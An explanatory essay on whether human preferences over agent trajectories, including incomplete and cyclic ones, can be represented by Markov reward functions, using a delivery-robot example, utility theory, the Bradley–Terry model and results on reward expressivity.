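# Can preferences over trajectories be represented by a reward function? Partial orders and non-transitive human judgement

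## Trajectories, orderings and reward sums: the terms of the question

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a program receives a number, called the reward, after each action. It adjusts its behaviour to make the sum of its rewards as large as possible. The agent's designers therefore have to express what they want as one number per step. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, turned this practice into a general claim in 2004. His reward hypothesis holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar (single-number) reward.

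People who judge behaviour usually compare two things an agent did rather than give each a number. They find one better, find them equally good, or cannot say. Whether a sum of rewards can always represent such judgements is a mathematical question, but it also matters in practice because engineers now train robots and language models on rewards inferred from them.

### A robot and its routes

Suppose a robot can take four routes to carry a parcel from a depot to a customer's door. Its dispatcher cares about two things: how long the delivery takes and how often the robot crosses a street without traffic lights.

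| Route | Minutes | Crossings without lights |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 6 | 3 |
| Canal | 8 | 2 |
| Park | 10 | 1 |
| Market | 11 | 3 |

A state describes the situation at one moment, here the robot's position and whether it still holds the parcel. An action is what the robot does next, such as turning left or waiting. A trajectory is the sequence of the robot's states and actions. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or a probability for each available action. A policy and a starting state determine a single trajectory if no chance is involved, but the same policy can produce many different trajectories if pedestrians might step out or wheels might slip.

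A Markov reward depends only on the current step: the state, the action and perhaps the state that follows. A charge for every crossing is a Markov reward. An extra charge for the third crossing of a trip is not, unless the state includes a count of the crossings so far. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

G(τ) = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

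Here τ is the trajectory and r₁, r₂, r₃ are the rewards after its first, second and third steps. With γ = 0.9 and one step per minute, a reward of 20 for the delivery adds about 11.8 to the return if the robot arrives at step six, and about 7.7 at step ten. On a task that is sure to end, γ can also be 1, which makes the return a plain sum. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a return orders trajectories with the same start. One trajectory ranks at least as high as another exactly when its return is at least as large.

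Suppose the robot earns 20 for the delivery and loses 1 per minute and c per crossing, without discounting. With c = 1, the returns of Road, Canal, Park and Market are 11, 10, 9 and 6. With c = 3, they are 5, 6, 7 and 0, which moves Park from third place to first. The engineer who picks c therefore decides how much delay a crossing is worth, even if nobody consulted the dispatcher. The sizes of the numbers have no meaning of their own. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that a reward of "7" gets its meaning from the preferences over behaviour that it represents, so two reward functions that produce the same ordering express the same goal.

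### Preferences, gaps and cycles

The basic relation is "at least as good as", written ≽. The dispatcher strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) when A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A. She is indifferent between them when each is at least as good as the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) puts two conditions on this relation at the start of its account of rational preference:

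- Completeness: for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

The dispatcher strictly prefers every other route to Market, which is slower than all of them and crosses at least as many streets. If the path through the park splits around a pond and both branches take equally long, she is indifferent between them. If a repair then makes the left branch ten seconds quicker, she will send the robot left.

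Road and Park are harder to compare, because one is four minutes faster and the other has two fewer dangerous crossings. If the dispatcher has no view about how many minutes a crossing is worth, then neither route is at least as good as the other, and they are incomparable. This differs from indifference, because making Road ten seconds faster would break a tie but here leaves her as undecided as before. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets an expert give any of four answers to a comparison (first better, second better, equivalent, incomparable). Its motivating case is the same conflict between speed and safety in autonomous driving. A dispatcher who ranks Market last and leaves the other three routes unranked has a partial order, which is transitive but not complete.

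The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sorts gaps of this kind by whether and how they could be resolved. The dispatcher may not yet have seen the accident figures, which would leave her with only one possible ranking. She may be able to settle the matter in several ways, with nothing to determine which. Or the advantages may have no common measure, so that no amount of reflection would help. Many economists identify preference with choice. On that reading gaps cannot occur, because the robot must leave by some route and so the dispatcher always chooses. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead take preference to be a judgement that explains choice, and on that reading she can pick Road without having judged it better. This distinction matters for any method that learns from recorded choices.

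Transitivity can also fail when different properties decide different comparisons. Suppose the dispatcher chooses the safer route when two routes differ by two minutes or less, and the faster one when they differ by more. She then prefers Canal to Road and Park to Canal for safety, but Road to Park because it is four minutes faster. Each comparison seems sensible, yet her strict preferences form a cycle. Indifference can fail to be transitive too. In the encyclopedia's row of coffee cups, each cup has one more grain of sugar than the last. Neighbouring cups taste alike, but the first and last do not.

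### Three questions about one ordering

The question of whether preferences "fit a reward function" can mean three things. The first is whether the ordering has a utility function, which assigns a number to each whole trajectory so that A ≽ B exactly when A's number is at least as high as B's. The second is whether those numbers can be split into rewards for the separate steps. The third is whether the numbers also give the right ranking of gambles, where the robot will follow one trajectory or another with certain probabilities.

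For a finite or countable set of trajectories, a utility function exists exactly when the ordering is complete and transitive. A set is countable if its members can be put in a numbered list, as all finite-length trajectories can when there are finitely many states and actions. The ordering must be complete and transitive because the numbers that represent it are ordered that way. *An Elementary Proof That Well-Behaved Utility Functions Exist* (Voorneveld and Weibull, 2016) gives a short construction showing that these conditions are also sufficient. It lists the trajectories in any order, assigns them the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and defines u(A) as the total weight of all trajectories no better than A, including A itself.

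- If A ≽ B, then by transitivity whatever is no better than B is no better than A either, so u(A) ≥ u(B).
- If A ≻ B, then A's own weight counts towards u(A) but not towards u(B), so u(A) > u(B).
- If A ≽ B fails, completeness leaves only B ≻ A, and so u(B) > u(A).

Suppose the dispatcher ranks Park above Canal, Canal above Road and Road above Market, and we list the routes in the order of the table. The utilities are then 15/16 for Park, 13/16 for Canal, 9/16 for Road and 1/16 for Market. The third line of the proof would fail for an incomplete ordering. Any two numbers are either equal or ranked, so assigning numbers to two incomparable routes adds a judgement that the dispatcher never made. For uncountable sets, such as those with continuous positions, there must also be a countable collection of options that separates every strictly ranked pair. Lexicographic orderings, in which one objective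 has absolute priority over another, can violate this condition.

A utility function for whole trajectories need not be a sum of per-step rewards. Suppose every trip crosses a bridge halfway, and the robot can take either the street or the footpath on each side. The dispatcher dislikes a change of surface, so she ranks street–street and path–path above both street–path and path–street. This ordering can be complete and transitive, in which case a utility function represents it. But if the state at the bridge includes only the robot's position, no Markov reward can produce the ordering. Together, the two uniform trips collect the same rewards as the two mixed trips, since each pair includes the street and the path once before the bridge and once after it. The two pairs therefore have equal total returns, so the uniform trips cannot both have higher returns than both mixed trips. Discounting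 does not change this, because it shrinks the rewards after the bridge by the same factor in all four trips.

The example depends on what the state includes. If the robot's state at the bridge also contains the surface it arrived on, a penalty for changing surface becomes a Markov reward, which solves the problem. For a fixed set of states, the limit extends beyond this example. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that there are orderings of trajectories that no Markov reward captures. Making one behaviour rank highest is a much weaker requirement than reproducing a whole ordering. A bonus for every stretch of street is enough to put street–street on top. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) draws the same distinction for policies, where a Markov reward can always express a task that consists of one fixed, deterministic policy, but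 a task that consists of an ordering of all policies is a stronger requirement.

Comparing gambles requires information about how much better one trajectory is than another, which the weights in the construction above do not contain. With the routes listed as in the table, an even chance of Park or Road has an average utility of 12/16, which is below Canal's 13/16. If the routes are instead listed as Park, Canal, Road and Market, the utilities of the first three become 15/16, 7/16 and 3/16, and the even chance averages 9/16, which is above Canal's 7/16. The dispatcher's ranking of the routes is the same in both cases, so it cannot determine whether the gamble is better than Canal.

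Muslimani and colleagues use a small driving example in which a safe trip has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A policy that drives safely nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 4, so it ranks above staying parked. If the crash is instead −100, the order of the three outcomes is unchanged, but the policy's expected return falls to −1 and staying parked ranks higher. The size of the penalty determines how much risk is acceptable. At −50, driving is worthwhile if the chance of a crash is below one in six, and at −100 it must be below one in eleven. If preferences over gambles satisfy further conditions, the expected-utility axioms, then a utility function exists whose averages rank the gambles correctly. That function is unique once its zero point and unit are fixed.

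### Learning a reward from comparisons

Since good rewards are hard to write by hand, engineers often infer them. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the common procedure. A person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. Clips take less effort to judge than full trajectories. A neural network assigns a reward to each step, and the sum over a clip is that clip's score. The Bradley–Terry model then turns the two scores into the probability of a choice:

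P(A ≻ B) = exp(G(A)) / (exp(G(A)) + exp(G(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G(A) − G(B))))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. The engineer fits the network by maximum likelihood, adjusting it until the choices people made are as probable as possible under the formula. If people pick a Park clip over a Road clip in eight comparisons out of ten, and there are no other data, the best fit puts Park ahead by the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the agent to maximise the fitted reward.

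The same formula is used for language models, where the options are two responses to one prompt. The reward model usually gives the whole response one score, so the remaining assumption is that one number per response is enough. For clips, the formula also assumes that a clip's value is the sum of its rewards over steps, which is doubtful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites 2022 work by Knox and co-workers for the finding that labels computed from the reward sums of short clips do not match human judgements. This could happen because, if the reward depends only on time, a clip that ends at the customer's door and one that ends in a blind alley may have the same sum, even though a person would prefer the first.

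The formula also requires preferences to be complete, because P(A ≻ B) and P(B ≻ A) always add up to one, which leaves no probability for the answer "neither". A probability of one half can't represent that answer because it behaves like a tie, which any increase in A's score would break. Drago and colleagues note that the usual practice is to discard a comparison when an expert declines to choose.

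In the Bradley–Terry model, scores make preferences transitive because the odds multiply along a chain. If people favour A over B by four to one, and B over C by four to one, they must favour A over C by sixteen to one, or about 94 per cent of the time. Transitivity alone would require only a majority for A. The model allows for noise, so three single answers can still form a cycle by chance, and with these odds about 7.5 per cent of triples do. But the model excludes cycles in the underlying probabilities, such as the one the dispatcher's rule for Road, Canal and Park would produce if she applied it consistently. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists such cycles among the ways human preferences violate the model, and traces them to different attributes dominating different comparisons.

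There are four main views on these assumptions. Defenders of the reward hypothesis hold that a scalar reward is enough for any goal that meets reasonable standards of rationality. Critics of per-step rewards reply that a rational ordering can depend on history, risk or several objectives in ways that no Markov reward can express. Advocates of partial orders drop completeness and represent preferences with a set of utility functions, so that one option is better than another only if every function assigns it a higher value. Advocates of pairwise modelling drop transitivity and use a preference function, which gives the probability P(A, B) that people prefer A to B without assuming that each option has an underlying score.

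## The exact test for whether an ordering is a sum of rewards

An exact test can determine whether some Markov reward agrees with every comparison in a finite list of comparisons between trajectories. The test works because a return is linear in the rewards. If the designer doubles the reward for one step, that step's contribution to the return doubles and the other contributions stay the same.

### Trajectories as vectors of counts

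List every pair of a state and an action that can occur. For each pair, count how often a trajectory τ uses it, but let a use at step t count as γᵗ⁻¹ instead of 1. The resulting list of numbers is the count vector φ(τ). If a robot waits at the depot for two steps and then leaves, and γ = 0.9, its entry for waiting there is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and its entry for leaving is 0.81. Let r be the list of rewards for the same pairs, in the same order. The return multiplies each reward by its count and adds up the results:

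G(τ) = r·φ(τ)

With a reward of −1 for waiting and 5 for leaving, the robot's return so far is −1.9 + 4.05 = 2.15. If rewards also depend on the next state, the list contains triples instead of pairs, and the rest of the argument stays the same.

The designer knows the comparisons and wants to find the rewards. A strict preference for A over B gives her a linear inequality in r, and a tie gives her an equation:

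- A ≻ B requires r·(φ(A) − φ(B)) > 0.
- A ~ B requires r·(φ(A) − φ(B)) = 0.

Some conflicts are easy to see. Suppose a robot has to water the plants and sweep the floor, its state is only its position, and γ = 1. If it takes the same actions in the same positions equally often whichever task it does first, both trajectories have the same count vector. Every Markov reward then gives them the same return, so none can represent a dispatcher's preference for having the floor swept last.

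A trajectory can be described by features other than its counts of state–action pairs. Abdelkareem and colleagues give the general form U(τ) = θᵀψ(τ), where ψ(τ) is a list of features of the whole trajectory and θ is a list of weights to learn. A Markov reward is the case where the features are the discounted counts. The test below applies to any choice of features.

### When comparisons cancel

Let d₁, d₂, … be the differences φ(A) − φ(B) for the strict preferences, and e₁, e₂, … the differences for the ties. A standard result about linear inequalities, a theorem of the alternative, implies that exactly one of these statements is true:

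- Some reward r satisfies r·dᵢ > 0 for every strict preference and r·eⱼ = 0 for every tie.
- There are weights λᵢ ≥ 0, at least one of them positive, and weights μⱼ of either sign, such that Σ λᵢdᵢ + Σ μⱼeⱼ = 0.

The weighted sum in the second statement is a cancellation. A compatible reward, whose returns agree with every stated comparison, therefore exists exactly when the comparisons have no cancellation. If the designer knows only that A is at least as good as B, that comparison can have any non-negative weight in the sum, but at least one strict preference must still have a positive weight.

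The two statements cannot both be true. If they were, multiplying the cancelling sum by r would have to give zero, but the ties contribute nothing and the strict preferences contribute a positive number. The other half of the proof is geometric. All weighted averages of the dᵢ form a closed and bounded convex shape, and all combinations of the eⱼ form a flat space through the origin. If the two do not meet, a hyperplane (the equivalent of a plane in any number of dimensions) separates them. The direction perpendicular to that hyperplane, pointing toward the dᵢ, is a compatible reward.

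The smallest interesting case has two states and two actions, like the bridge trips with their two surfaces. The agent chooses a or b in state s₀, moves to s₁, and chooses a or b again. There are four trajectories:

| Trajectory | a in s₀ | b in s₀ | a in s₁ | b in s₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1 | 0 | γ | 0 |
| ab | 1 | 0 | 0 | γ |
| ba | 0 | 1 | γ | 0 |
| bb | 0 | 1 | 0 | γ |

The rows for aa and bb add up to (1, 1, γ, γ), and so do the rows for ab and ba. Every Markov reward therefore satisfies

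G(aa) + G(bb) = G(ab) + G(ba)

Suppose the designer wants the agent to use each action once, so ab and ba are equally good and both better than aa and bb, which are also equally good. This ordering is complete and transitive, but no Markov reward represents it, because ab ≻ aa requires a higher reward for b than for a in s₁, while ba ≻ bb requires the opposite. If each of these two comparisons has a weight of 1, their differences cancel. Abel and colleagues base their impossibility proof for trajectory orderings on this example.

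Markov rewards can produce only eight of the 24 strict rankings of these four trajectories. In those eight, the worst trajectory differs from the best in both actions. For example, if aa is best, bb must be worst. If ab were worst instead, aa would rank above ba and bb above ab, so the total reward of aa and bb would exceed that of ab and ba. But the two totals must be equal, because each pair contains the same actions at the same steps.

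A cycle is the simplest cancellation. If the dispatcher prefers Canal to Road, Park to Canal and Road to Park, the three differences add up to zero whatever the count vectors are, since each route appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

(φ(Canal) − φ(Road)) + (φ(Park) − φ(Canal)) + (φ(Road) − φ(Park)) = 0

No choice of states, features or discount factor can remove this cancellation, whereas the two-state cancellation depends on how the trajectories are described. Suppose the description gives every trajectory its own entry, which is 1 for that trajectory and 0 for all others. The weights on these entries then assign a number to each whole trajectory, so they form a utility function. A weighted sum of the differences between winners and losers can now be zero only if each trajectory has the same total weight as a winner and as a loser. In that case, a path that starts at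 a strict preference and keeps moving from winner to loser eventually returns to a trajectory already visited, so the comparisons contain a cycle. For finitely many comparisons, only cycles (including those that pass through ties) rule out a compatible utility function. All other obstacles to a Markov reward come from information that its states leave out.

The test is exact only for finite lists of comparisons. An infinite list may have no compatible reward even if it contains no cancellation. Suppose the dispatcher always prefers fewer crossings and uses travel time only to break ties. If no trip takes more than 60 minutes, a penalty of 1 per minute and 61 per crossing gives her ordering. If trips can be arbitrarily long, every finite list of comparisons still has a compatible reward, but no single crossing penalty is large enough for every list.

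### The same problem in probability theory

Mathematicians first solved this problem for judgements of likelihood. Bruno de Finetti asked when a person's ranking of events by likelihood agrees with some assignment of probabilities. An event is a set of possible outcomes, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of those outcomes, just as a return is a sum of rewards. His main condition was that adding the same outcomes to two events, when neither already contains them, must not change which event is more likely. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) sets out his conditions, which every probability assignment satisfies. Whether meeting them guaranteed a matching probability assignment remained open until 1959, when Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found a counterexample with five outcomes.

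Their counterexample also works for rewards. Suppose the robot drives past five houses, numbered 1 to 5, and either leaves a leaflet at each house or drives on. If its state is its position, then a Markov reward gives each house a fixed value for a leaflet, and the return is the sum of the values of the houses served plus a constant. Let the dispatcher have these four preferences among others:

- houses 1 and 3 over house 4
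- houses 1 and 4 over houses 2 and 3
- houses 3 and 4 over houses 1 and 5
- houses 2 and 5 over houses 1, 3 and 4

Houses 1, 3 and 4 each appear twice among the preferred sets and twice among the others, and houses 2 and 5 appear once in each. The two sides therefore have the same total value whatever the houses are worth, so no values fit all four comparisons. Yet Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed that comparisons of this form can be part of a complete and transitive ordering of all 32 sets that meets de Finetti's condition. The dispatcher could find that every added leaflet leaves her other comparisons unchanged and still have an ordering that no Markov reward produces. The two-state ordering fails de Finetti's condition, because changing the first action reverses the preference between the second actions.

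According to *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011), five is the smallest number of outcomes for which an ordering can satisfy de Finetti's conditions without agreeing with any probability assignment. The paper also shows that the smallest cancellation that can occur in an ordering that satisfies them involves four comparisons.

Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also found the missing condition, and Dana Scott restated it in 1964 using linear algebra. It applies to any two equally long lists of events in which each outcome appears as often in one list as in the other. If each event in the first list is at least as likely as its counterpart in the second, then none may be strictly more likely. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) describes this as an infinite list of axioms, since the lists of events can have any length.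 *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) recounts how Scott proved that the condition is sufficient by separating sets with a hyperplane. The proof for rewards above works the same way. Rewards are slightly less constrained than probabilities because they can be negative.

### Orderings with gaps

The classical theorem concerns complete orderings, but designers usually have only a partial list of comparisons. It is therefore important to distinguish a reward that is compatible with those comparisons from one that represents the ordering. A reward represents the ordering if, for all trajectories A and B, A has at least as high a return as B exactly when A is at least as good as B.

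The dispatcher ranks Market last and has no view about the other three routes. With 20 for the delivery, −1 per minute and −c per crossing, the undiscounted returns are 14 − 3c for Road, 12 − 2c for Canal, 10 − c for Park and 9 − 3c for Market. Market comes last for every c ≥ 0, so all of these rewards are compatible with her comparisons. The reward ranks Road above Canal and Canal above Park if c is below 2, and reverses that order if c is above 2. If c is exactly 2, all three routes have a return of 8 and are ranked as equal, so no value of c leaves them unranked, as she does.

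No other reward can do so either, because any two returns are either equal or ranked. An ordering with even one incomparable pair therefore has no representation, though many rewards can be compatible with it. How the engineer's final reward compares the incomparable pairs depends on some feature of the algorithm, such as its starting point or its bias toward small numbers.

Abel and colleagues define a reward function as "realizing" a partial ordering if each comparison in the ordering also holds between the returns. They put no condition on the pairs that the designer leaves out, so their positive results concern compatible rewards and do not show that a reward can leave a pair unranked. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) models human feedback as a partial order with ties allowed, and gives each trajectory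 several utilities instead of one.

### Finding a reward or proving that there is none

The test also applies to orderings of policies, because the expected return of a policy is r multiplied by its expected count vector, the average of φ(τ) over the trajectories the policy produces. Abel and colleagues study three kinds of task in environments with finitely many states and actions: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of trajectories with a fixed number of steps. For each kind, they prove that there are tasks that no Markov reward captures.

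Their examples fail for different reasons. In one, the acceptable and the unacceptable policy differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. Their expected count vectors are identical, so the difference is zero and a single strict preference forms a cancellation. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) argue that this is not a failure of reward, because goals are preferences over what happens, and two policies that always lead to the same events cannot differ in how well they serve a goal. This objection seems right, but it does not apply to the two-state task, where different trajectories do occur. Abel and colleagues show that no change to the discount factor or to the transition rules between states would let a reward express that task.

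Abel and colleagues also describe a robot that must go all the way around a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Whether a clockwise step is good depends on which way the robot was already moving. If the state contains only the robot's position, no Markov reward can make the clockwise and counterclockwise policies better than all the others.

A set of acceptable policies can place a strict or a loose requirement on the reward. The strict version requires all acceptable policies to be optimal and all others to be worse. The loose version lets acceptable policies differ in value as long as each is better than every unacceptable policy. Suppose that in the two-state example every policy is acceptable except bb. A reward that is higher for a than for b in both states meets the loose requirement. No reward meets the strict requirement, because if aa, ab and ba have the same return, the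 equation G(aa) + G(bb) = G(ab) + G(ba) implies that bb has that return too.

Abel and colleagues' main positive result is that a computer can settle the question in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The method is linear programming, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. For strict preferences it amounts to this:

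maximise ε, subject to r·dᵢ ≥ ε for every i and −1 ≤ r(s, a) ≤ 1 for every pair

Without the limits on r, multiplying all rewards by a constant could increase ε without end. Ties are added as equations. If the largest ε is positive, the r that achieves it is a compatible reward. If the largest ε is zero, no compatible reward exists, and the solution of the dual problem (a companion problem that standard solvers handle at the same time) contains the weights of a cancellation. For ab ≻ aa and ba ≻ bb, these weights are one half each. The designer can use the weights to see which of her comparisons conflict.

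For sets of acceptable policies, comparing every good policy with every bad one could take too long, since the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Abel and colleagues instead compare the good policies only with bad ones that differ from a good policy in a single state. Any other bad policy can be improved one state at a time until it is optimal, and these changes must pass through one of the neighbours already checked.

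The result depends on allowing rewards to take any value. If the designer may use only 0 and 1, the problem for policy orderings becomes NP-hard, so probably no efficient method solves every case. Abel and colleagues prove this by translating a logic puzzle into an ordering of policies. Each yes-or-no variable gets two end states and an action that leads to either with equal probability. Ranking this action strictly between a guaranteed reward of 0 and a guaranteed reward of 1 forces one end state to be worth 1 and the other 0, which sets the variable. Further comparisons encode the puzzle's clauses, so finding the rewards would solve the puzzle.

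A reward that works in one environment may also fail in another. In Abel and colleagues' example, the agent starts in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability and is supposed to choose a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₂. In one environment, a₁ keeps the agent where it is and a₂ moves it to the other state, so the desired behaviour leads to s₁. In the other environment, the effects are swapped, so the same behaviour leads to s₂. Rewarding s₁ works in the first environment and rewarding s₂ works in the second, but no reward that depends only on the state works in both.

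This example is weaker than it looks because a reward for choosing a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₂ would work in both environments. Abel and colleagues only suspect that similar failures exist for rewards that depend on actions. The problem also concerns policies more than trajectories. A policy produces different trajectories in different environments, but a given trajectory has the same count vector in all of them if γ is the same. If the set of environments is known and finite, the designer can put the constraints from all of them into one linear program.

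Abel and colleagues tested how often a task, meaning a set of acceptable policies, has no Markov reward. They ran their algorithm on 200 random tasks per setting in small environments, varying six properties, including the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor and how much the acceptable policies differ from each other. The standard environment had four states and three actions, which gives 81 deterministic policies, and usually two of them were acceptable. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no Markov reward. Fewer tasks lacked one under the loose requirement than under the strict one, and more lacked one when the acceptable policies were less alike.

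The last finding has a simple explanation under the strict requirement. If two policies that visit every state are both optimal, then so is any policy that follows one of them in some states and the other in the rest. Two policies that differ in several states therefore cannot be the only optimal ones. The experiment shows that failures also occur outside specially constructed examples, but it is weak evidence of how often real goals fail, because people do not choose their goals by drawing policies at random. It also did not include trajectory orderings.

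When the program finds no reward, an approximation may still be useful. Drago, Mussi and Metelli give an efficient algorithm for finding Markov rewards that approximate a utility function over whole trajectories. They measure the error by how much worse the best policy is when it is chosen using the approximate reward instead of the original utility.

### Adding memory to the reward

There is a general way to turn a utility function for trajectories into rewards if these can depend on the past. Let h be the history so far and t the next step, and write h·t for the history with t added at the end. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for t as the change in utility:

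r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

When the agent adds up these rewards without discounting, every intermediate utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is the utility of the complete trajectory minus that of the empty history. Since all trajectories begin with the same empty history, their returns have the same order as their utilities.

In the two-state task, let u be 1 for ab and ba and 0 for every other history, including the unfinished ones. The first step then always earns 0, and the second earns 1 if its action differs from the first. The designer could also set u(a) to one half. Taking a first would then earn one half immediately, but the total for each complete trajectory would be the same.

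With a discount factor below 1, the designer has to divide the reward at step t by γᵗ⁻¹ to undo the discounting. At γ = 0.95, the same change in utility needs a reward about 160 times as large at step 100 as at step 1. If chance affects what happens, u has to rank gambles over trajectories correctly, as well as the trajectories themselves.

The main drawback is memory. An agent that chooses between two actions for 20 steps can produce 1,048,576 different histories, even if chance plays no part. If each history has its own reward, experience with one provides no information about another. Abel and colleagues give this growth in the number of histories as a reason to study Markov rewards, and Bowling and colleagues note that a limited agent or observer may be unable to compute a reward that depends on the full history. The agent's decisions also become harder. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh observe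 in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) that if the expected-utility axioms are the only restriction on preferences, every ordering of trajectories is possible, and the best decision can depend on everything that has happened so far.

Most tasks need much less memory than this. In the two-state example, s₁ only needs to include the first action, like the surface in the state at the bridge. The choices in s₁ then have four separate rewards instead of two, so the reward differences for ab ≻ aa and ba ≻ bb no longer cancel. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) followed up the earlier impossibility result with a procedure for constructing states. According to Bowling and colleagues, this procedure resolves the counterexample.

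The idea predates the recent debate. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Fahiem Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove proposed that designers attach rewards to formulas in temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events. For example, the robot might receive a reward for reaching the customer only if it has already collected the parcel. Their algorithm identifies the facts about the past that the formulas depend on and adds them to the state, so that ordinary planning methods work.

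The designer has to know what matters about the past to write such a formula. When she does not, the method in *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (2024) infers the missing memory from recorded behaviour and rewards. It uses integer linear programming to find a reward machine, a small automaton that changes its internal state when certain events occur and uses that state to determine the reward. The method recovered history-dependent rewards in simulated office and breakfast tasks.

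Whether this counts as a defence of reward depends on who chooses the states. Abel and colleagues take the states as given, arguing that a designer has to work with the environment and agent she has. If she can add any memory she likes, every utility function becomes a sum of rewards, so the claim that reward is sufficient no longer rules any out. Bowling and colleagues instead look for a condition on the preferences themselves, temporal γ-indifference, under which a reward for the current step is enough. Neither approach helps with cyclic preferences or unranked pairs of trajectories, because the change in utility is defined only if the ordering has a utility function.

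## The view that a scalar reward suffices for any rational goal

John McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", and Sutton described it in almost the same words in an AIhub interview. Bowling and colleagues combine this definition with Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising a sum of rewards. They conclude that if both are right, a program that can learn to maximise any such sum has all that intelligence requires.

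The reward hypothesis, whose usual wording Bowling and colleagues credit to Sutton and Michael Littman, is easy to confuse with a later thesis. In *Reward is enough*, which Sutton co-wrote, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that maximising reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities studied in natural and artificial intelligence, such as perception, language and social skill. Their thesis concerns what an agent will learn if it maximises reward, whereas the reward hypothesis concerns which goals a reward can express. A delivery robot might learn to talk because customers who understand it open the door sooner, even if some human goals have no reward function. Every goal might also have a reward function, but agents might need far too much experience to become intelligent by maximising it. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) reply to the 2021 thesis in *Scalar reward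 is not enough*.

Defenders of the hypothesis start from conditions on preferences and prove that any preferences that meet them can be represented by a reward function. This is a better argument than a long list of goals that engineers have turned into rewards, which would not prove the hypothesis because the next goal might be an exception. Anyone who proposes a counterexample has to say which condition it violates and why a reasonable person may violate it.

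### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

The conditions apply to gambles. A history is the sequence of an agent's observations and actions so far, and pA + (1 − p)B is a gamble that leads to A with probability p and to B otherwise. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave four axioms for preferences over gambles:

- Completeness: the same condition as for trajectories, but now for every pair of gambles. This excludes incomparable gambles.
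- Transitivity: again the same condition, now for gambles. This excludes cycles.
- Independence: A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p between 0 and 1, excluding 0. This excludes preferences between A and B that depend on what else might have happened.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some p the gamble pA + (1 − p)C is exactly as good as B. This excludes absolute priorities, such as a refusal to accept any chance of an accident, however small, for a faster delivery.

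Independence is the least obvious of the four axioms. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* defends it with the example of a coin that has already landed but that nobody has looked at. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that snow has closed the pavements, in which case a van takes the parcel. Otherwise the robot takes the route the dispatcher has chosen, either Canal or Road. Her choice matters only if it has not snowed, so it seems that she should choose Canal exactly when she would choose it without the possibility of snow.

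By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if some utility function u represents them and gives each gamble the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Only the zero point and unit of u are arbitrary.

The proof constructs this function. Suppose the dispatcher ranks Park first, then Canal, Road and Market. Set u(Park) = 1 and u(Market) = 0. Continuity guarantees that each of the other routes has a break-even point, which is the chance of Park, with Market otherwise, that she finds exactly as good as that route. Suppose her break-even points are 70 per cent for Canal and 60 per cent for Road. Then u(Canal) = 0.7 and u(Road) = 0.6. By independence, she can replace Canal in any larger gamble with the equivalent gamble on Park and Market. Every gamble therefore reduces to some probability of getting Park instead of Market, and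 she prefers a higher probability. This settles comparisons that her ranking of the four routes leaves open. For example, an even chance of Park or Road has a utility of 0.8, so she prefers it to Canal.

### Turning the slogan into a claim

Bowling and colleagues make four assumptions about what the reward hypothesis means. They take "goals and purposes" to be a preference relation over gambles on finite histories. The relation does not depend on any particular environment, because they hold that a goal comes before the circumstances in which someone pursues it. The environment and the agent's policy determine how likely each history is.

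A second assumption connects preferences over histories to preferences over policies. One policy is at least as good as another if the gamble on histories it produces is at least as good at every step from some step N onwards. A robot that starts the day by charging its battery may be behind for an hour and still have the better policy, as long as it eventually gets ahead and stays ahead.

For the "cumulative sum", Bowling and colleagues allow a separate discount factor for each kind of step. Let t₁, t₂, t₃ be the steps of a history, each consisting of an observation and an action. The value of a policy after n steps is the expected value of the first n terms of this sum:

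r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …

A constant factor gives the usual return, and a factor of 0 marks the end of an episode. With a factor of 1 throughout, the definition also covers agents that maximise their average reward per step, because if one policy has a higher average than another, its total reward eventually becomes higher and stays higher.

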